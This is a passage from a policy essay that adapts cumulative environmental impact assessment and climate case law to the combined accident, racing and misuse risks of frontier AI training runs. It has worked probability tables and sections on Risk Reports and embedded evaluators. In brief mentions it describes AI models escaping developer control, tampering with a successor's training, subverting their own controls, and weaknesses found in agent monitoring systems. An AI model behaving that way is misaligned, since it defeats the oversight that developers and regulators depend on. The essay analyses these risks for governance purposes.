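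Papadatos has the better argument for organisations with few technical staff. Hugging Face is an AI company whose engineers could use an open model during an attack, but most hospitals have nobody who could. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had initial access. Such systems are probably common in poorer countries, so those countries could gain the most from cheap models and suffer the most from attacks.

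A developer can give defenders some of the benefit earlier by letting them use its closed model before any open model matches it. This helps only the organisations the developer selects, which may well be large companies in rich countries. Before counting a defensive benefit from the example run, the assessor should ask who would get early access and whether they have the staff to use it.

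## Adding up the risk and judging whether a run's share is significant

After estimating the example run's own accident risk and its effects on racing and on the spread of capabilities, the assessor has to combine these figures with the risks of the other four runs. The assessor can then judge whether the example run's share is significant. For greenhouse gases, combining the contributions mostly means adding up tonnes.

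### Why emissions add up and AI risks may not

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, and warming rises almost in proportion to the total that people have emitted. A network of European human rights institutions, citing the IPCC, made this point to the European Court of Human Rights in *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, a 2025 case about oil and gas exploration. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes. If the coal-fired station emits 5 million tonnes a year for 40 years, it will warm the planet by about 0.00009°C. That can be calculated even though it is too small to measure, and 8,000 such stations would cause about 0.7°C of warming.

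AI risk has no common unit like the tonne for emissions. One run might mainly help criminals break into networks, while another might produce a model that escapes its developer's control. Even if the assessor counts only one kind of event, such as a serious accident within a year, they cannot simply add the risks of several runs.

Suppose each of n runs has a chance p of causing a serious accident, and the chances are independent, meaning an accident in one run doesn't change the chance of an accident in another. The chance that a given run causes no accident is 1 − p, and the chance that no run causes one is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If each of the five runs has a 2 per cent chance, the total is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. Without the example run it would be 7.8 per cent, so that run adds 1.8 percentage points.

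Developers use similar methods, so their risks are probably not independent. If the risks were perfectly correlated, either all five runs would cause an accident or none would. The total would stay at 2 per cent, and the fifth run would add nothing. The actual correlation is probably somewhere between these extremes. For instance, there might be a 10 per cent chance that the training method all five developers use has a hidden flaw that gives each run a 20 per cent chance of an accident. Each run's own risk is still 2 per cent, but the total is 6.7 per cent.

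| How the five risks are related | Chance of at least one accident | Added by the fifth run | Expected number of accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.6% | 1.8 points | 0.1 |
| Possible shared flaw | 6.7% | 0.8 points | 0.1 |
| Perfectly correlated | 2% | None | 0.1 |

An assessor who knows nothing about the correlation can still put limits on the chance of at least one accident. It lies between the riskiest run's own chance and the sum of all the runs' chances, which here are 2 and 10 per cent.

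Correlation lowers the chance of at least one accident, but not necessarily the expected harm. If each accident cost $10 billion, the expected cost would be $1 billion in all three cases, because perfectly correlated accidents are rarer but come five at a time. Emergency services might also cope worse with five at once. Correlation lowers the expected harm only if later accidents do less damage than the first, and the extreme case is human extinction, which can happen only once.

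The assessor can judge how closely the risks are related by asking whether the developers build on the same software, buy data from the same suppliers and rely on the same safety tests. Finding the same fault in several companies' models is good evidence of a common cause.

### Dividing the total among developers

One developer's contribution can also look small because any of several developers could cause the disaster alone. Imagine three developers, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Whichever succeeds first decides the outcome. Each has only a 10 per cent chance of aligning its system, which here means that the system harms nobody and stops dangerous rivals from appearing. The chance that at least one developer succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent, and 90 per cent of those cases end in disaster, so the total risk is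 89.3 per cent.

| Number of developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Total risk of disaster | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The third developer adds 2.9 points to the total, but its share would be 29.8 points if the total were split equally. Both figures are correct because they measure different things.

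The marginal share of 2.9 points is the change in risk if one developer stopped and the other two continued. A regulator needs this figure to predict the effect of a decision about that developer alone. But it is a poor way to divide responsibility, because all three developers can report 2.9 points, which together account for only 8.6 points and leave about 80 unassigned.

Dividing the risk equally among the three developers accounts for all of it, but treats a careful developer like a careless one. It also greatly overstates how much stopping one developer would reduce the risk.

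A Shapley share divides the total in a way that allows for differences between developers. The assessor considers every order in which the developers could start, notes how much risk each adds when it joins, and takes the average. Here each developer comes first, second and third equally often, so its share is the average of 72, 14.4 and 2.9, which is again 29.8.

Equal shares and Shapley shares differ when the developers' runs carry different risks. If one run has a 4 per cent chance of an accident and another has an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one accident is 4.96 per cent. Equal shares would be 2.48 percentage points each, but the Shapley shares are 3.98 and 0.98. Calculating Shapley shares takes a lot of work, since an assessor with five developers needs a risk estimate for each of 31 combinations.

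For the example run, the choice of method hardly matters if the risks are independent, because the marginal share is 1.8 points and the Shapley share is 1.9. It matters more with the possible shared flaw, where the shares are 0.8 and 1.3 points, and with perfect correlation, where they are zero and 0.4.

All these figures for the example run leave out racing. If all four rivals cut their testing in response to the run, this adds an indirect risk of 1.9 points. That doubles the run's marginal share, calculated with independent risks, to 3.7 points.

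A regulator with authority over all three developers in the extreme case could also remove the whole 89.3 points by stopping all of them, but it would probably overlook this option if it ruled on one developer at a time.

### Harm that builds up without a single disaster

The formula suits what Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls decisive risk. This is the risk of an abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Kasirzadeh contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

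Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, distrust hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier problems would have been an existential threat on its own.

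Kasirzadeh compares this process with the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total may change the climate irreversibly. The arithmetic is harder for AI, though, because the disruptions interact. Suppose a region's emergency teams can handle cyberattacks on two hospitals at a time. Three criminals, each using a different company's model, attack three hospitals on the same day, and patients die. If any one of the attacks had not happened, the region would have coped. Each model's marginal share is therefore 100 per cent of the disaster, and the three shares add up to 300 per cent. For the three developers racing to build a superintelligent system, the marginal shares added up to far less than 100 per cent. Shapley shares always add up to the total, and here each model's would be a third.

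Kasirzadeh argues that the difficulty of tracking so many interacting effects is a reason to build better monitoring and simulations. That is fair, but an assessor cannot use them yet, and Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds for later research. The six-step method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does not fill the gap, since the paper does not claim that the method works for diffuse risks such as labour market disruption. These risks matter because, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, the most probable insidious risks will likely come from the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical domains.

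Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of decisive risk, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. In the two-tier procedure for training runs, the study of the example run could therefore estimate the risk of an accident. The general assessment could follow the slower harms, since nobody could trace a loss of public trust, for example, to one training run.

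### The defence that a share is negligible

Courts have often rejected the argument by governments and oil companies that their own contributions to climate change are too small to matter. A developer may make the same argument about its part in the total risk from AI training runs, even if it accepts that the total is dangerous.

The best-known example is the Dutch Supreme Court's *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019). Urgenda, an environmental foundation, wanted the Dutch government to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government replied that Dutch emissions were minimal compared with the world's and that it could not solve the problem alone. The court of appeal agreed that the government could not solve it alone, but held that it still had to act within its capabilities, alongside other states. Otherwise every state could excuse itself by pointing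 to the others, and people would have no effective remedy.

The Supreme Court upheld the order. According to ESCR-Net's *The State of the Netherlands v. Stichting Urgenda*, it too rejected the argument about a negligible share and stressed how much accepting it would damage global efforts. The judgment also relies on the physical fact that every emission raises the concentration of greenhouse gases and so brings the critical limits closer.

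In *Greenpeace Nordic*, the European Court of Human Rights considered ten licences that Norway had granted in 2016 to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. The judges said that they could not assess the licences "in a vacuum" and had to consider their cumulative consequences for the climate. They did not require proof that the harm would not have happened "but for" the government's failings. They found a sufficient link to climate harm even though the companies had since given up all ten licences. They also noted that EU law prohibits project-by-project assessments that disregard the projects' combined emissions. Norway still won, because the judges were satisfied that a full assessment would take place before Norway approved any production.

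Cornerstone Barristers' *How the Climate Change Advisory Opinion from the International Court of Justice* (2026) reports that at least two courts used the ICJ's opinion in 2026. One case, in Paris, concerned a French law that makes large companies plan against serious risks from their activities. The oil company TotalEnergies argued that the law could not cover global warming because no single company can stop it. In June the court rejected that argument, relying heavily on the ICJ's opinion, and gave TotalEnergies six months to add the emissions from burning its fuels to its plan.

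In January, the District Court of The Hague held that Dutch policy did not make an "equitable contribution" to the 1.5°C goal and failed to protect the residents of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. An appeal was pending in July.

Both courts were applying national law. In *‘Hope With Teeth’*, Fisher and Gordhan (2026) caution that the ICJ's opinion has limited authority within national legal systems. They add that *Urgenda* is specific to the Dutch system, in which courts can apply treaties directly. In Canada, where courts generally cannot do this, a federal court said in September 2025 that the opinion could guide its interpretation of domestic law, but it struck out the climate claim before it as too broad, while allowing the plaintiffs to amend it.

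American courts have reached different conclusions about whether a particular share of emissions is significant. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the US Supreme Court treated the emissions of American vehicles, about 6 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, as a meaningful contribution to global warming. In *Washington Environmental Council v. Bellon* (2013), a federal appeals court found the climate effect of five oil refineries too small to discern and held that the environmental groups had no standing to sue.

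The example run's developer accounts for about a fifth of the total risk, which puts it in a much weaker position than the refineries or the Dutch government. But that share would still be trivial if the total risk were trivial, and no court has findings about AI comparable to the IPCC's findings about the climate. A sensible defence lawyer would therefore dispute the size of the total and say little about the developer's share.

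The developer could also argue that its run adds nothing because its risk is perfectly correlated with its rivals' risks. All five developers could make this argument, so the Dutch court of appeal's objection to states that excuse themselves by pointing to one another applies here too. However, the Supreme Court's point about every emission does not apply, because an extra tonne always raises the concentration of greenhouse gases, whereas a perfectly correlated run would leave the chance of at least one accident unchanged. To answer the developer's argument, the assessor needs evidence about the correlation. Even if the correlation is perfect, every run raises the expected number of accidents.

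### The defence that someone else would do it

The substitution argument has had more success in court, and the outcome has often depended on the evidence. In *Urgenda*, the Dutch government relied on the EU's emissions trading system, which caps total emissions for the sectors it covers. The government argued that if Dutch companies emitted less, companies elsewhere in the EU could use the spare permits. The court of appeal refused to assume that other member states would do less than the Netherlands. The government also warned that companies would move production to countries with weaker rules, but it did not substantiate this.

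Some months earlier, the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales had refused permission for the Rocky Hill coal mine in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019). The mining company argued that the emissions would occur anyway because other mines would supply the coal. Chief Judge Preston rejected this argument, and AUSPUBLAW's *Wrong place, wrong time* (2019) credits the expert evidence on coal demand and other issues.

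Preston also found what a summary on Mondaq calls a "logical flaw" in the argument. A project's unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical project elsewhere might have the same impact. However, *Gloucester Resources case* notes that climate change was not the primary reason for refusing the mine.

Other courts have accepted the argument. In 2016 Queensland's Court of Appeal let stand a finding that the proposed Alpha coal mine would not increase global emissions, because power stations would otherwise burn coal from elsewhere. In 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal overturned an order that would have made Shell cut emissions, including its customers', by 45 per cent. Shell could have met much of that target by no longer reselling other producers' fuel, but other traders would then have taken over the business, so the court saw no reason to expect lower emissions. The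 environmental group that had sued Shell appealed.

Norway's Supreme Court did not answer directly in 2020, when it upheld the Barents Sea licences by eleven votes to four. It called the net effect of Norwegian oil and gas exports on world emissions complicated and controversial, but found that the authorities had assessed this effect thoroughly when they opened the area. The government had told parliament, for example, that Norwegian gas could replace coal.

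The Shell ruling is easier to defend than the Queensland one because a trader that stops reselling fuel leaves the world's supply unchanged. A new mine adds coal to the market, which tends to lower the price and raise consumption, so other mines would be unlikely to replace all of its coal if it were blocked. The UK Supreme Court relied on similar research about oil in *Finch*.

The substitution argument can be stronger for AI than for coal when the danger is misuse, because a tonne of coal can be burned only once, while any number of criminals can use the same freely downloadable model. If an equally capable model is already available without safeguards, withholding another may make little difference, provided that the conditions in the GovAI brief hold.

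The argument is much weaker for accidents. If one mine stays closed, another may dig more coal to replace its output, but nobody would have to replace the example run if it were cancelled, because the other four developers were going to train their own models anyway. Cancelling it would therefore remove its accident risk, except to the extent that this risk overlaps with theirs. A rival might buy the unused chips and train a larger model, but the developer would have to show that this was likely.

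Governments can also make substitution less likely. No single country controls the world coal market, but a country with authority over several of the five developers can impose the same conditions on all of those developers. None of them can then claim that a domestic rival would carry out the run with weaker safeguards.

The assessor should therefore treat substitution as a factual claim and ask which developer would take over, when, and with what safeguards. *Urgenda* suggests that the party making the claim should support it. An AI developer may find this difficult, since its competitors keep their plans secret. If it cannot support the claim, the assessor should deduct nothing for substitution.

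### Ways to decide what is significant

A regulator could set a fixed limit, divide up an agreed total, or ask the assessor for a reasoned judgement. Each approach depends on something that does not yet exist for AI.

Fixed limits are common in older industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur at most once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. In Britain's nuclear industry, an annual risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between these figures, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

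Such limits need reliable estimates. Aircraft engineers can test a part until it breaks and consult the records of millions of flights, whereas AI assessors have very little data on actual harm. Even if all training runs were alike, an assessor would need to see about 300 runs without a serious accident to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below 1 per cent per run. At five runs a year, that would take 60 years.

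*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore recommends that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. It regards regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the risk limits, because setting them means weighing possible harm against benefits and the cost of precautions. A limit for each run must also account for the number of runs.

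One way to start from the total is to use a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that the world can still emit while keeping a given chance of staying below a temperature limit. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, the IPCC put the budget at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court used the idea in *Urgenda* to explain why postponing cuts means that later cuts must be steeper.

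An AI risk budget could cap the chance of a serious accident from all of a year's runs together. If the cap were 1 per cent and five developers shared it equally, each could use 0.2 per cent. The total risk could not exceed the sum of the five shares, so the cap would hold however correlated the risks were, as long as each estimate included the effects of racing. The example run, with a risk of 2 per cent, would use ten times its developer's share and twice the whole budget.

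To set up such a budget, governments would have to agree on a total, a unit to measure it in and a way to divide it. For the climate, they have agreed on the first two but still argue about the third. In *Urgenda*, the court of appeal refused to accept a smaller cut for the Netherlands than for rich countries as a group, noting the country's high income per person. AI has no agreed total and no common scale for comparing, say, a large theft with a loss of control. Equal shares would encourage a company to split itself in two, while shares based on past size would protect the leaders from new competitors.

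The budget would also have to work differently over time. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so emissions use up a carbon budget permanently. Much of the accident risk from an AI model ends when its developer withdraws it, so a yearly allowance would fit better. Released weights can't be withdrawn, so their risk would have to count against every later year's budget.

Measurement is the most serious obstacle. An inspector can work out a power station's emissions from the coal it burns, but a developer's risk has to be estimated, and a low estimate would be worth a great deal of money. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that limits may encourage companies to produce artificially low risk estimates. A budget would strengthen this incentive, especially if companies could sell the unused part of their share.

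The remaining approach is reasoned judgement, in which the assessor explains in writing why the run's contribution is or is not significant, considering how severe, likely and reversible the harm is and how much of it the run accounts for. Many environmental assessors already work this way. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests defining "minimal" and "substantial" increases by comparison with a base case and leaving a margin of safety for errors. It recommends "good, not perfect" thresholds over waiting for better evidence.

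Sound judgement takes experience, and AI assessors have few past cases to learn from. An assessor who has studied twenty reservoirs can compare the predictions made for them with what happened afterwards. Two assessors of the example run might start from the same facts and reach opposite conclusions, and neither could cite a precedent.

Despite this weakness, reasoned judgement is the only approach a regulator could use now. A presumption based on the ICJ's reasoning about the climate, which looks first at the combined harm, would make it more consistent. If the combined risk of all current and planned runs may be significant, the assessor would presume that each of the largest runs makes a significant contribution. The developer could rebut this with evidence, for instance that its model had no dangerous abilities or that its risk overlapped almost entirely with that of models already in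 use.

For the example run, the assessor would report that the five runs have a combined risk of 2 to 10 per cent, before accounting for any effect of racing. The run's marginal share could range from zero, if the risks are perfectly correlated, to 3.7 percentage points, if they are independent and all four rivals cut their testing. Even a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident is high by the standards of aviation or nuclear power. The assessor should find the run's share significant unless the developer can show that its risk almost entirely duplicates the others'.

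## Acting on the findings and checking that the assessment was done properly

An EIA informs a decision but does not dictate it, so the example run could still go ahead even if its share is found to be significant. The US Supreme Court took this view in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a ski resort in a national forest. It held that the American law on impact statements forbids "uninformed" decisions but not "unwise" ones, and that the government could issue a permit without a finished plan for reducing the harm.

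Other rules tie the decision more closely to the study. A 2014 amendment to the EU's EIA directive requires a permit to include the authority's conclusions on the project's significant effects and any conditions it sets to limit them. ITLOS wrote that states should assess greenhouse gas emissions "with a view to mitigating and adapting to" their effects on the sea. It also quoted an earlier tribunal's view that procedural duties may matter as much as substantive standards, or more.

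An AI regulator would do better to follow the European rule. For every significant effect in the study, the decision should either set a condition or explain why it sets none. Regulators in the United States would need new legislation for this, since developers there do not need a permit to train a model.

### Matching measures to contributions

A condition helps only if it reduces one of the contributions that the assessor has estimated.

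| Measure | What it mainly reduces | Can one state impose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer testing before release | The run's own accident risk | Yes, on developers subject to its law |
| Pauses for testing during training | Accidents during training and internal use | Yes, on the same developers |
| Stronger security and limits on access | Misuse, theft and imitation | Yes, on the same developers |
| A minimum testing period for every developer | Racing | Only for rivals subject to its law |
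| Delay until rivals accept the same precautions | Racing and aggregate risk | It can impose the delay, but foreign rivals may refuse |
| A limit on the total risk from all runs | Aggregate risk | No, unless every developer is subject to its law |

Staged training would suit the example run. The regulator could require the developer to pause on the twentieth day, when the run reaches 10²⁶ operations, and twice more after that, to test the unfinished model. Three pauses of four days each would lengthen the hundred-day run by 12 per cent. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage inside the company before its release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor.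 Tests during the pauses would miss any ability that appears only in the last weeks, so the developer would still have to test the finished model.

The regulator can use the assessor's figures to decide which condition to impose first. In the earlier example, imitators matched the new model after six months instead of nine, which led to 120 extra break-ins. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that a thief takes the weights at launch and publishes them. Theft would raise the number of extra break-ins from 120 to 360, so a 10 per cent chance of it adds 24 on average. Better security that halved the chance of theft would prevent 12 break-ins. Stricter limits on customers who collect the model's answers in bulk could prevent 80, if they delayed imitation from six months to eight. The regulator should start with those limits, unless theft could also expose an ability much more dangerous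 than breaking into networks.

Postponing the launch by three months would remove the diffusion effect, because imitators would catch up in the ninth month, when open developers would have reached that level anyway. This works only if no rival launches a similar model in the meantime. Legitimate users would also lose three months of benefits. The accident risk would come later but stay the same, unless the developer used the extra time for testing.

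Anthropic has promised to delay in some circumstances that depend on its competitors. A regulator could adopt a similar rule and let the example run start once three of the four rivals accept the same testing period, or after six months at the latest. The deadline prevents two rivals from blocking the run forever by refusing, but they could still refuse and gain six months on their competitor. The rule would work much better if the regulator could delay the rivals too.

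### What one state can achieve

This example keeps the earlier assumption that each of the five runs has a 4 per cent risk of a serious accident without testing, and that eight weeks of testing halve it. If each extra week cut the risk by the same number of percentage points, another four would bring it down to 1 per cent. This is optimistic, because at that rate sixteen weeks in total would remove all the risk. The example also assumes that the regulator has authority over four of the five developers, that the risks are independent and that nobody reacts to anybody else.

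| Decision | Chance of at least one serious accident |
|---|---|
| All five runs go ahead with eight weeks of testing | 9.6% |
| The example run gets four more weeks | 8.7% |
| The regulator refuses the example run | 7.8% |
| Four developers get four more weeks | 5.9% |
| All five developers get four more weeks | 4.9% |

Lengthening the tests at four companies reduces the total by more than twice as much as refusing the example run, and refusal would deny one developer its whole model. The general assessment should therefore propose conditions for all the developers together, and the individual study should add conditions suited to its own run.

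The regulator should also require developers to share what their tests find. In the earlier example, all five developers used a training method that may have a hidden flaw, and the total risk was 6.7 per cent. If the example run's tests had an even chance of revealing the flaw, and the other four developers could repair it once they knew, the total would fall to about 3.4 per cent, even though only one company had done the extra work.

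Sometimes the assessor will find that only joint action would help much. In the earlier case of three developers building superintelligent systems, stopping one of them reduced the total risk by only 2.9 percentage points, from 89.3 per cent. In such cases, the assessor should name the governments that must agree and state how far the total risk would fall if they all acted. Anthropic similarly says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers. Anthropic also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence.

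A government should not use such a finding as an excuse for doing nothing at home. The Dutch courts rejected that excuse in *Urgenda*, and the table shows how much one government could do with authority over four of the five developers. A government with authority over only one could do much less, and might contribute most by sharing the study with other governments.

### Monitoring and publication after approval

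Every figure in the study is a forecast, so someone has to check later whether it was right. The Convention on the Law of the Sea contains two monitoring duties, which ITLOS explained in paragraphs 346 to 349 of its opinion. The first, in article 204(1), requires states to try, as far as practicable, to monitor the risks and effects of marine pollution as a whole. They must collect data and analyse it using "recognized scientific methods", a standard the Tribunal called exacting.

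The second part of article 204 is stricter. States must keep watch on the effects of activities they have permitted or take part in, wherever these happen and whatever the nationality of those carrying them out. Both duties are continuing, so a single inspection after the project opens is not enough.

Article 205 adds a duty to publish the results or give them to international organisations, which should make them available to all states. The Tribunal explained in paragraph 351 that sharing information about risks is one of the most effective ways to protect the sea.

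These articles do not apply to AI, but their two levels of monitoring would suit a general assessment combined with individual studies. For the industry as a whole, a regulator could track:

- the number and size of training runs, and how many days each developer spends on testing
- how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models on dangerous abilities
- serious incidents and near misses
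- how much AI has increased novices' success at dangerous tasks since 2021

For the example run, inspectors would check whether the developer had met the permit's conditions, how many customers it had blocked for collecting answers in bulk, and whether anyone had copied the weights. They would also compare the forecasts with what happened. If open models caught up in four months instead of six, the run would have added five months of exposure, and the estimate of extra break-ins would rise from 120 to 200. The permit should specify in advance what happens in that case, such as tighter limits on access to the developer's next model.

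The regulator would learn very little from counting accidents alone. Even if each of the five runs had an independent 10 per cent risk of a serious accident, five times the forecast, the chance of a year without one would be 59 per cent. Near misses and shorter testing periods would give an earlier warning.

The requirement for recognised methods would be hard to meet. Jackson and colleagues explain that the methods of the nuclear and aerospace industries assume that engineers can list in advance the ways a system may fail, which is a poor assumption for language models because people use them for almost anything. Jackson and colleagues see promise in Bayesian networks, diagrams of causes and probabilities that an analyst can update after each test or incident, and call for institutions that can keep these networks up to date. But the networks need expert estimates, and good ones are difficult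 to obtain.

The regulator should keep developers' schedules confidential because disclosing them could encourage racing, but it could publish the total risk, the conditions and each developer's record of compliance. Other governments should get more detail than the public, since their residents share the risk and many of those governments have no frontier developer of their own to question.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

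Companies keep secret much of what an assessor needs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company cannot share publicly for commercial reasons.

Anthropic promises to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. For each type of catastrophe, it has committed to analysing the absolute risk that remains after its precautions, giving an overall assessment, and explaining whether the benefits justify the risk. It must also say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. Few environmental permits require as much candour about the total risk. If Anthropic departs from the precautions described in one report, it must record noteworthy changes, usually in the next report, which is a form of monitoring.

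A Risk Report is still not a cumulative assessment of training runs. It covers existing models, including some that Anthropic uses only internally, but not the runs that five companies are planning. The overall assessment concerns Anthropic's own models and conduct, and the policy requires a comparison with competitors only in some cases.

Anthropic also judges its own work, since its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a report is adequate and what to do in response. Outside review is compulsory only when the report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must report on whether the omissions were reasonable.

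Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticised the February version of the policy because no Risk Report can block a release. According to Mowshowitz, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic regards this as an advantage, because staff will write more honestly if their words cannot stop a product. Karnofsky's argument has some merit, because people writing a report that could block a valuable model have a reason to play down the danger. But the solution is to have somebody else write or check the report. A regulator should not give up its power to act on bad findings just to encourage companies to report them.

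Outside review has already had some effect. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, the reviewers saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report in line with the updated review.

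### Evaluators inside the companies

In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers access similar to that of its own staff. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Until recently, outside evaluators worked on much more restrictive terms. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account (METR, 2026).

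Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can insist on removing information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified.

Even these terms leave the public with much less evidence than METR sees. In November METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In it, METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". An assessor concerned about a race between developers has to take that reason seriously, but outsiders cannot check the conclusions when most of the best evidence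 is missing.

OpenAI announced embedded assessments with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. The assessors publish independently, but the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allow the company to remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers can at least learn what it could not examine.

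OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but praises the choice of partners and points out that OpenAI acted voluntarily.

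A more basic objection is that evaluators have no power of their own. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but the point about authority still holds. Anthropic compares the arrangement to examiners working inside large banks, but a bank cannot tell its examiners to leave.

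This access is still useful. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. An assessor who relied on the developer's own description would probably have missed them. Legislators could supply the missing authority by giving evaluators a right of entry that the company cannot withdraw and requiring them to report to the regulator.

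A cumulative assessment would also require evaluators to examine several companies at once. The closest precedent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same month. The pilot shows that rivals will give the same evaluator access, but it examined the risk from misaligned AI agents already working inside the companies, not how the companies' next training runs might affect one another. Only a regulator with a legal right to see all five plans could assess those effects reliably, perhaps using METR or a similar body for the technical work.

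### How well environmental assessors do it

Environmental assessors have had decades of practice with cumulative effects, but their record is poor. Lance McCold and James Holman examined 89 American environmental assessments from 1992 and found that only 35 mentioned cumulative impacts. In 2002 Lourdes Cooper and William Sheate reviewed 50 British environmental statements and found that just under half mentioned cumulative effects and fewer than a fifth discussed them. Both samples are old, so practice may have improved since.

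Courts have found similar faults. Michael Smith studied 25 decisions from 1995 to 2004 in which an American federal appeals court ruled on challenges to assessments of cumulative effects. Government agencies lost more than half of the cases, often because they had left out other projects or given no reasons for their conclusions. People mostly sue over assessments that look weak, so this does not mean that half of all assessments were unlawful.

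In 2006 Peter Duinker and Lorne Greig concluded that cumulative assessment as practised in Canada might be doing more harm than good. They gave several reasons, including poor treatment of future projects and a focus on getting individual projects approved. Their main complaint was that Canada expected each developer to study cumulative effects within its own project's EIA. The developer of one mine has little information about other mines and no control over them, and the developer of the example run is in the same position with other runs.

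There is less evidence on whether the studies change decisions. A 2004 review by Matthew Cashmore and colleagues found that EIAs of all kinds had limited influence on the approval and design of projects, mainly because authorities did not build them into the decision. Influence is hard to measure, since a developer may quietly drop the worst part of a plan before submitting the study. Cumulative assessments are unlikely to have done better, since so many of them barely discussed cumulative effects.

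This record is a reason to have a public office carry out the general assessment for AI, and to have someone other than the developer review each individual study. A legal duty alone might produce five reports that each cover cumulative risk in only a paragraph.

### A checklist for the reviewer

A reviewer with limited time should look for five faults.

| Fault | How to check |
|---|---|
| Moving baseline | Look for the change since a fixed date as well as the change over the latest models. Compare the date with the one in the previous study. |
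| Rivals left out | Compare the runs in the study with the regulator's register. Check that the study allows for secret runs and for rivals' reactions. |
| No total stated | Find the combined risk of all the runs, with a range and the assumption about correlation. |
| Share called negligible without a test | Ask for the figure, the method of dividing the total and the level that would count as significant. If the developer relies on substitution, ask who would take over, when and with what safeguards. |
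| No link from finding to condition | Take each significant effect in turn and find the condition that reduces it, the person who checks it and the response if it fails. |

The reviewer can apply most of these checks without repeating the assessor's calculations. A study that passes may still contain bad estimates, so the reviewer should also trace one figure back to its evidence, preferably one that would change the decision if it were wrong, such as the benefit of an extra week of testing.

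### Reviewing the example run

Suppose the developer of the example run submits a draft with three conclusions. The first is that the new model would raise a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen by one percentage point over existing models. The second is that the model's contribution is negligible because its accident risk of 2 per cent is similar to that of competitors' models. The third is that the company will maintain strong safeguards.

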